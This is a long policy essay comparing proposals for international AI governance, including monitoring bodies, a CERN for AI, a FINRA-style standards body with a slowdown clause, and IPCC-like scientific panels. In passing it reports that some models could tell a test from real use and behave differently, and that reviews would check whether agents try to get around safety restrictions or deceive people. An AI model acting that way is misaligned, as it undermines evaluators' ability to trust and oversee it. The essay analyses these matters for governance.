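The **Advanced AI Governance Organization** is the only regulator among the four. It would write international safety standards, help governments implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues count audits, certificates and licences as monitoring, and describe three degrees of it.

| Degree of monitoring | Precedent in the paper | What it could mean for AI |
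|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The Paris Agreement on climate change | Registering training runs and reporting on compliance with standards |
| Review of governments | ICAO for aviation, the International Maritime Organization for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering | Checking that each country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, enforces them |
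| Inspection | IAEA safeguards, in part | Finding large data centres and inspecting them |

The paper does not recommend any one of these. It attributes the question of whether inspections might be necessary to "some observers", and warns that the more intrusive monitoring is, the harder it will be for countries to agree on it. In his announcement, Ho likewise writes only that the organisation "may also" monitor compliance. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, listed the power to inspect first among the things an authority could do.

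The paper's overview of functions is a little more definite. It marks monitoring as a "maybe" for ensuring that developers build and use AI safely, but as a "yes" for managing geopolitical risks, such as states weakening their rules to get ahead. This makes sense, because a state that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to hold back. Unfortunately, Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult between rival powers.

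Countries would need a reason to join. The organisation could offer money and technical help, or make access to AI and computing power conditional on membership. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Even softer pressure can work. Many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they see an advantage in doing so.

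Import restrictions are the closest thing in the paper to a sanction, and they could be powerful against a company that sells abroad. They would do little about a military system, or about a model that a company uses only for its own research. The aviation comparison also makes them look easier to enforce than they would be, because a government can see an aircraft arrive but may not notice its citizens using a foreign model online. Ho and colleagues don't give the organisation the power to fine a developer, shut down a data centre, or refer cases to the Security Council as the IAEA can.

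The organisation would mostly verify standards, but the paper allows that it might also verify limits. It notes that oversight of data centres might reveal large training runs that are "subject to international controls", and it discusses arms control treaties for AI as a more distant possibility. States might be reluctant to sign these for fear that others would cheat secretly or that inspectors would learn too much. Automated monitoring of training runs could ease the worry about inspectors, but the paper notes that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

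The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If many more groups can eventually afford such training, standards that only a few large companies follow would not protect anyone from the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments might then explore controlling inputs such as chips, although this would burden ordinary users of the same hardware.

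They also expect the organisation to have trouble with its basic work. International standards take a long time to write, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may be outdated and widely available today. A small club of like-minded countries could move faster but might find it harder to recruit other countries later.

### Hassabis: from an IPCC to a CERN

In October 2023, Hassabis said the world should treat AI risk as seriously as climate change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He proposed starting with a body like the IPCC, followed by an equivalent of CERN and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI. This order is cautious, because the body with any power over companies comes last and is only a possibility.

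By 2025 he was talking more about how hard it would be for countries to agree. He told Axios at the Paris AI summit that February that rules had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete, but that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) adds that he had no specific plan for cooperation and cited climate change as a bad sign. Sixteen months earlier he had wanted to start with a body modelled on the climate panel, but the history of climate policy suggests that a respected scientific panel can do its job well without getting countries to act.

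Two months later, Hassabis said he wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). These standards would cover more than OpenAI's 2023 restrictions, which applied to deployment and security. But Hassabis didn't say whether they should be compulsory or who would check compliance. He said that cooperation among countries, companies and researchers in "the final steps of AGI" kept him up at night. He thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

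In June he again called cooperation on regulation necessary but difficult in the current geopolitical situation, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation", which is general enough that almost any company could support it.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. He replied "I think so", according to a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He then described his dream of an international CERN for AI, in which the best minds would do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" and philosophers, economists and social scientists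 would help decide what the technology is for. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

Advocates of AI safety applauded. Wright was less impressed, because nobody expects all the other companies to agree to a pause soon, so Hassabis risks little by saying he would join one. The criticism is fair, but a conditional offer can still be sincere, and many arms control agreements consist of promises that each side would be foolish to keep alone.

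Such an offer can succeed only if each laboratory is confident enough that its rivals will stop too. To use invented numbers, suppose a laboratory values a pause by everyone at 3, carrying on at 2 and pausing alone at 0. It prefers a general pause, but it should stop only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%, so the laboratory carries on. At 95% each, the chance is 77%, so it stops. Better verification could therefore raise the odds enough to turn a general wish to pause into an actual pause, but Hassabis's answer at Davos did not mention verification.

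### What a CERN for AI would do that a regulator would not

Because a CERN for AI would do the development itself, its staff would know the most advanced systems at first hand, whereas a regulator's inspectors depend heavily on what developers disclose. Countries and companies that shared the results would have less reason to race one another. If the project were also clearly ahead of everyone else, it could slow down to study a problem without losing the lead.

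Supporters disagree about what the project should do. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would research safety while companies continued to develop AI. Hassabis wants a project that would complete AGI. According to a listener's notes on a DeepMind podcast, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still considered a CERN the best path for the last few years before AGI because it would improve safety. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes further than the paper he co-wrote. His project would develop AI for global, civilian use and become the leading developer over time, though he concedes that the idea is far from ready for policymakers to adopt.

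In Europe, "CERN for AI" can also mean an industrial project. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for one, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a plan for publicly funded research into trustworthy AI, partly to remedy Europe's weakness in technology. Such a laboratory might do useful work, but it wouldn't take charge of the final steps to AGI unless it overtook the American and Chinese developers.

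The most drastic version is the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. The forum post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes it as the world's only advanced AI facility, with a ban on anyone else doing such work independently. Unlike a plain copy of CERN, MAGIC would restrain the existing laboratories, so it would need inspectors as well as scientists.

Hassabis's Davos answer can mean that the leading developers would merge their work, or that they would send scientists to a shared laboratory and keep their own programmes. He has not said clearly which he wants. If companies keep their programmes, the race continues alongside the CERN. A merger could end the race, at least among those who join, but Google would have to share its most valuable research just as that research was about to produce returns. In that answer, Hassabis did not offer models, chips or staff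 from Google, or say who would decide that the final steps had begun. A company with a lead would be tempted to claim that they had not.

### Power, secrecy and the states outside

The more successful a CERN for AI was, the more power it would concentrate. If it were the only organisation with AGI, no competitor could offer an alternative or expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled its council would have extraordinary influence. The United States is unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member state on a technology this important, while weighting votes by financial contribution would put the richest members in charge. Supporters can reply that a few companies already hold much of this power and answer mainly to their owners. This is a good argument for public control, but it is weaker support for a single laboratory, because governments could also exercise control by regulating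 several laboratories.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on secrecy. CERN can publish its results because a discovery about particles gives nobody a weapon, but an AGI laboratory would have to guard its models closely. Ho and colleagues suggest that their safety project should publish its safety findings and license commercially valuable discoveries to members. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so there would often be arguments about whether to publish a discovery or license it. Every member would also worry that another member's scientists were passing ideas to a military programme at home. Chatham House, the British policy institute, points out that even a CERN-like body for safety alone would need privileged access to the AI laboratories' models and data.

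Military work would be an immediate problem for a CERN for AGI. CERN's convention forbids it, while Google sells AI services, including DeepMind's, to the American and Israeli militaries, according to Perrigo. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the technology for military purposes. Hassabis defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He called DeepMind's work on cyber defence and biosecurity very important for the West. Someone could believe this and still want a laboratory that includes China, but worrying about who will win makes it harder to share the final steps with China.

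If China or another major power stayed out, the project would be one alliance's AI programme, despite its international name. That might still be better than several companies racing, since two large programmes could negotiate more easily than a dozen. Ho and colleagues also suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could calm a race by making falling behind less disastrous. But the excluded power may well see the coalition as a hostile bloc and speed up its own work. By the standard Hassabis set at Davos for a pause, an agreement that covered only the West would be no use.

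In April 2026, Hassabis still wanted international coordination on safety but thought the geopolitical climate made it very hard, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reported that three months later he proposed an American-led watchdog that could begin without China's agreement and would be able to screen advanced models and coordinate a slowdown.

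## Demis Hassabis's 2026 plan for a standards body led by the United States

Hassabis published the plan on 14 July 2026 in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later their models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the American market. The plan is much more detailed and much less international than his earlier remarks about a CERN or an IAEA for AI. A month after the essay appeared, Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him as head of Google DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

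The companies had a practical reason to want a regulator that summer, since a known test with a set waiting time is easier to plan for than a sudden order. In June the American government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, the developer of Claude, leaving its two strongest models temporarily disabled. Axios reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

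### What FINRA does, and what Hassabis copies

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in securities and watches the markets for manipulation, all funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to be members.

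Hassabis's plan copies the funding and the federal oversight. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire world-class technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. He told Axios that the board would have a majority of independent members and would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

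Brokers must belong to FINRA to stay in business, but under Hassabis's plan an AI company could ignore the new body until the law required otherwise. He doesn't mention fines, which FINRA can impose.

### From a benchmark score to a licence

The standards body would first choose benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep intruders out, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

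Frontier laboratories would then voluntarily share each new model for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, takes this to mean at least 30 days, but the wording sets a maximum, so a company that shared its model two days before launch would arguably comply.

During the review, the body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It would work on national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's large research centres. It could also check whether an AI agent tries to get around its safety restrictions or deceive people, and whether the model's reasoning appears in words that humans can read. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, and he wants AI laboratories to help fix critical weaknesses found after release.

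Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This would in effect be a licence. Hassabis does not say when the tests would become compulsory, what the pass mark would be, or who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

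His concern is reasonable, because a company that wanted to delay could always argue that the tests weren't ready, and it might be right. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They propose certifying a developer's processes and continuing to monitor its systems, because a one-time certificate for a single model soon goes out of date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to skip the voluntary stage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favours a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opens.

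### Measuring capability instead of compute

OpenAI's founders had suggested a threshold based on either capability or resources such as compute. Hassabis uses capability alone, while Amodei's plan starts from a compute threshold, according to Coin Insider.

A large advantage of a capability threshold is that it catches models that became powerful with little computation. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model three days after the essay, Kahn writes, many observers suspected distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation can take much less computation than the original training did, so a compute threshold might miss such a model, but a benchmark would show what it could do. A capability threshold would also still work if better algorithms reduced the computation needed for training.

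The trigger has the same disadvantage that a limit on capability growth would have had under OpenAI's 2023 proposal. An overseer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, but can test a model only after the developer has built it and perhaps begun to use it in-house. The trigger therefore works much better for regulating releases than for regulating training.

Scores are also noisier than they look. If the threshold is 70% on a benchmark of 200 questions, a model whose long-run accuracy is 72% would fall below it about a quarter of the time by chance. The result also depends on how many attempts the tester allows and which tools the model may use. A developer that preferred to stay below the threshold could exploit both the noise and these choices. Hassabis expects companies to try to reach the threshold, because he thinks they will want the prestige of being a Frontier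 Lab. That may be true while the tests are voluntary, but prestige will matter less once failing them keeps a product off the market.

His plan to update the thresholds as AI improves has a harder problem. If they rise with the frontier, the body will always have a manageable number of models to test, but a dangerous model stays dangerous when a better one appears. If the threshold were 70 points this year and 85 next year, a start-up's new model that scored 75 next year would be exempt, although it would be more capable than one that needed full testing a year earlier. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be present in open-source models beyond any government's control. To cover those models, his plan would need a second, fixed threshold set at the level where capabilities become dangerous.

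### The slowdown clause

Most of the plan concerns audits and standards, but it also allows for a limit on AI development. Hassabis writes that the system could be tightened if needed, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

The phrase "if deemed necessary" does not specify who would decide. It could be the board, the federal agency above it or the laboratories themselves, and they would probably decide differently. Independent scientists might call for a slowdown fairly early, while a government that wants to stay ahead of China might never call for one. Each laboratory would want to know that the others would stop too. The word "coordinating" suggests that the laboratories would have to consent, in which case the body would only bring them together and give them good technical advice.

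Hassabis does not explain how anyone would check compliance. The release tests would help little, because a company could keep training and delay its next launch. To see whether development had slowed, the body would need to know what the company's chips were doing and how much AI was speeding up its research. A panel of experts advising California's governor later recommended a way to get part of this information, by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues recommend guaranteed access to models that companies use internally, which would also help.

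Once passing was compulsory, the body could slow releases by withholding approval. Delays would hurt a company that needed the revenue, but they would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Foreign laboratories would also be a problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and a slowdown that excluded Moonshot would give it time to catch up.

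The plan therefore includes a possible limit but no way to verify it. The clause is still significant because the head of a leading laboratory put a slowdown into a published design for a regulator, where others could hold him to it.

### A national body with foreign reach

The body would be American, but its market rule would cover frontier models from any country, including open models. A French or Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to submit its model. Other countries might then copy the standards. Kahn compares this to drug regulation, where many countries' regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. Hassabis calls the plan a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and hopes it would lead countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks.

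This is a different kind of institution from one based on a treaty, as a comparison with the nuclear inspectors shows.

| | Hassabis's standards body | IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | American rules, once testing is compulsory | A treaty, and agreements with states |
| Who has the duty | Companies that deploy frontier models in the United States | States without nuclear weapons |
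| Who governs | Independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | A board of 35 countries |
| Military systems | Outside the market rule | Inspectors check that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons |
| After a breach | No access to the American market | Report to the Security Council |

Countries that join the IAEA get a say in how it works and can ask for its help. Under the Hassabis plan, the United States would have no obligations to other countries. Foreign companies would have to satisfy the American body, but their governments would get no seat on its board and no right to check what American laboratories were doing.

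The rule would also bind only developers who want to sell in the American market. As Kahn points out, a government that built a model for its own military would not care about selling it in America, and such a model could still be a catastrophic risk worldwide. The body could forbid American companies from offering a foreign open model that had failed, but people could still download the model once its developer had posted the parameters online.

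China has little reason to accept the arrangement. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says access to the American market is the only incentive the essay offers foreign companies, and notes that China had already called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Hassabis implies that somebody has to start and that the United States is best placed to do so. He is probably right about speed, since an American body wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. But other governments may be slower to adopt standards they didn't help write.

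Nguyen and colleagues also expect allied officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Hassabis briefed European officials before publishing his plan, which was useful diplomacy but gives them no vote.

### Can companies pay for their own examiner?

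Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's record is not very reassuring either. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities litigation and found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

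One of Hassabis's three protections against this is the board's independent majority. But FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and that evidently hasn't ended the complaints. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

Hassabis also wants the body to develop "held-out" tests, which developers cannot see in advance. At first it would consult the laboratories on its tests, because they know the models best. Secret tests would make it much harder to train a model specifically to pass them, but they would not stop the body from setting an easy pass mark to please its funders.

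The remaining protection in Hassabis's plan is third-party auditors, whose independence depends on who hires them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. California's panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Both changes seem more likely to work than adding another professor to the board, and either would fit into the Hassabis plan.

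### What became of the plan by December 2026

The early reaction was positive. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point, according to Kahn. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan, in which the new body would answer to the SEC.

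Companies that had not joined in the praise resisted. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to President Trump in mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, that a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

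OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face its first assessments.

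SAFA is still modeled on FINRA but drops the role of the SEC, which gives FINRA its authority. Without a federal overseer, SAFA could not by itself keep a model off the American market, and a slowdown agreed among three competitors would be easier to challenge under competition law. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan's enforcement powers remained undefined. The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December.

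The federal government preferred voluntary measures. In October Bessent urged the industry to police itself, and a new White House task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether the task force's leader would have any authority to develop standards or review models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). On 3 December the signatories of the White House's voluntary accord, including Google, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

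The closest thing abroad to the shared standards Hassabis hoped for was the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it in November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, though it was unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. The American and Chinese governments and Google had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

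## Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt: a scientific panel like the IPCC

Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt asked for much less than OpenAI's founders or Hassabis did. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, their article in the Financial Times of 19 October 2023, proposed a body that would tell governments what AI can do and where it is heading, and leave decisions about regulation to them. It appeared about two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then running Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot. He joined Microsoft in 2024, so the article is not evidence of Microsoft's position. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011.

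Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, published a summary of the plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), by Suleyman, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and five others. The five were Schmidt; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group; and the historian Philip Zelikow. Suleyman and Amodei both headed companies building large models. The summary does not commit any of the signatories' organisations to giving the panel money or data.

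### What the panel would do

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to report regularly on which models exist, their technical specifications, what they can do, what risks they pose, who is deploying them and where, and what they might be like in three years. Computer scientists and other researchers would run it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

Without the IPCC's word-by-word approval by governments, the panel could publish faster and more frankly, but governments would find its reports easier to ignore.

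Like the IPCC, the panel would do no primary research and propose no policy. Suleyman and Schmidt thought this would make it cheap to run and avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. They don't say what those conflicts are, but scientists who run their own experiments may grow attached to the results, and scientists who recommend a law may be suspected of choosing evidence to support it.

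The rule would be hard to keep. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to rely on agreed measurements of AI and to help produce them where none exist. Designing such a measurement is research, and it can have regulatory consequences. Under Hassabis's 2026 plan, for example, a benchmark score determines which companies face testing. Suleyman and colleagues also say the panel should avoid acquiring regulatory authority, but they say only that it would be purely fact-finding "initially".

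### Does understanding have to come before regulation?

Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that the world had to deal with lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of AI before rushing into "over-regulating". They said politicians needed to know what they were regulating and why.

Suleyman and Schmidt were right about the lack of information. A legislator who wanted to set the threshold missing from OpenAI's proposal, for example, had few independent experts to ask. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that most governments, even in advanced economies, still lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change.

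But "understand first" can become a reason to do nothing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They think evidence is irreplaceable, but that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

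This could happen with AI and biological weapons. The UN panel reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A government that waited for proof might get it only from an outbreak. The panel calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma".

Delays do more harm because AI advances quickly. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows 3.3-fold to 8-fold between annual reports, so a lawmaker who reads a report late in the year is reading about much weaker systems than those on sale.

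Suleyman and Schmidt called the panel a next step and mentioned "legal mechanisms" that might follow. They did not ask governments to stop legislating until the panel had finished. But they didn't say how much understanding would be enough to legislate, and a company that disliked a law could always say that the science wasn't ready.

Casper and colleagues have a better answer, which is to start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, could all do substantially more. If the important facts are inside companies, governments may need to require companies to disclose them before anyone understands enough to regulate the rest.

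### What companies choose to share

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but outsiders can test an AI company's unreleased models only if the company agrees or the law requires it. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

Suleyman and Schmidt accepted that their panel would need "sufficient transparency from leading companies". They hoped a trusted body would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required it. The Carnegie summary adds that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Where the panel could not get full access, it would compile whatever was public.

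This might partly work, because a company may well tell scientists who will keep the information confidential more than it would tell a regulator that can fine it. But voluntary reporting penalises honesty. If one developer reports all 10 of its safety incidents and another reports only two of its 30, the first looks five times worse in the panel's figures, although the second had three times as many. The first developer will probably report less in future.

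By July 2026, the UN panel had found that government experts still "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Companies also design most of the methods for testing their own models. The panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It wants independent assessment like that in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries.

Companies can also influence a panel through "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as regulated companies gaining control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. The paper distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to be an honest broker, but issue advocates would have supplied much of its evidence.

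The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN's expert committee maintain one advisory council for industry and another for civil society. Company representatives would keep the scientists up to date on risks and trends. They could also regularly tell the scientists which risks mattered, but would not have to hand over the underlying data.

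### Is the IPCC a good model?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposed the idea from the start. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* cites complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic about climate change and pressures scientists to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with people who share their views. The institute also feared that a panel on AI would end up approving models before their release. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just persuaded eight companies to test their most advanced models under government supervision.

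An opinion article on Fox News added that China and the EU would use seats on a panel to help their own companies. It also argued that no small group can grasp knowledge spread among so many engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and that markets handle this far better than planners.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the 2023 proposal. Suleyman and Schmidt's panel would have had no political appointees and no regulatory authority, so it could not have approved or banned anything. The argument that knowledge is scattered is strong against a central planner but weaker against a panel that only summarises what others have found. Markets also don't reveal what a company has learned about a model it has not released.

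The complaint about conformity is harder to answer. Ho and colleagues had doubted that a broadly representative commission would reach a consensus, and one way to reach it is to leave out disputed findings. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, said that it required broad scientific agreement before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement protects against alarmism, but it could also exclude a minority warning that turns out to be correct.

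Researchers with no sympathy for the free-market case have made a similar complaint. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel's first report plays down disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. The researchers want the panel to publish competing views and say how strong the evidence is for each, which seems a better remedy than having no panel.

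### The two panels that governments created

By 2026, governments had two bodies of this kind in operation. The first grew out of Sunak's summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. In October 2025 the team added an update because it thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

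The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The Office also reported that several companies had strengthened safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some models could also tell a test from real use and behave differently, which makes assessments based on tests less reliable.

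The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet. The American government objected that the selection was not transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

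Bengio and Ressa's panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, and that reliable methods were lacking for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He evidently thought regulation could begin before AI was fully understood.

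| | Proposed panel (2023) | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | Scientists; method of appointment left open | A chair commissioned by Britain | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| What does it cover? | Safety and security | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military AI |
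| Does it recommend policies? | No | No | Its mandate is "non-prescriptive" |
| Does it do primary research? | No, but it would help to create benchmarks | No, it summarises evidence | No, it synthesises existing research |
| Can it compel disclosure? | No | No | No |

The Safety Report is closer than the UN panel to what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for. It concentrates on safety, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content of its interim edition, *International Scientific Report* (2024). The UN panel covers much more, including jobs, culture and children's rights, and reports to an annual meeting of governments. It is not allowed to discuss military AI, which is a serious gap if states are racing partly for military reasons.

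Bengio leads both bodies, and he also addressed the Security Council in September 2026. Sharing a chair probably helps them avoid accidental contradictions, but it means their agreement counts for less. For example, the UN panel's statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill comes from the Safety Report.

### Who pays, and who can demand the facts?

The UN panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other help. Tucker and colleagues criticize it for not disclosing the amounts or conditions of this support, or publishing its members' declarations of interest. The General Assembly requires candidates to disclose conflicts, but its resolution does not provide for public access to those disclosures. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the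 panel.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding, but they would greatly strengthen the case for publishing every member's interests, because the panel has power only if people believe it.

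Tucker and colleagues also note that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Better rules on conflicts of interest would not fix this, because the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and if companies have not published a result, there may be nothing to synthesise.

This limits how much a scientific panel could help with the slowdowns that Altman and Hassabis have discussed. Independent scientists would be a natural choice to judge when a slowdown was needed, but they could hardly do so in time from published results alone.

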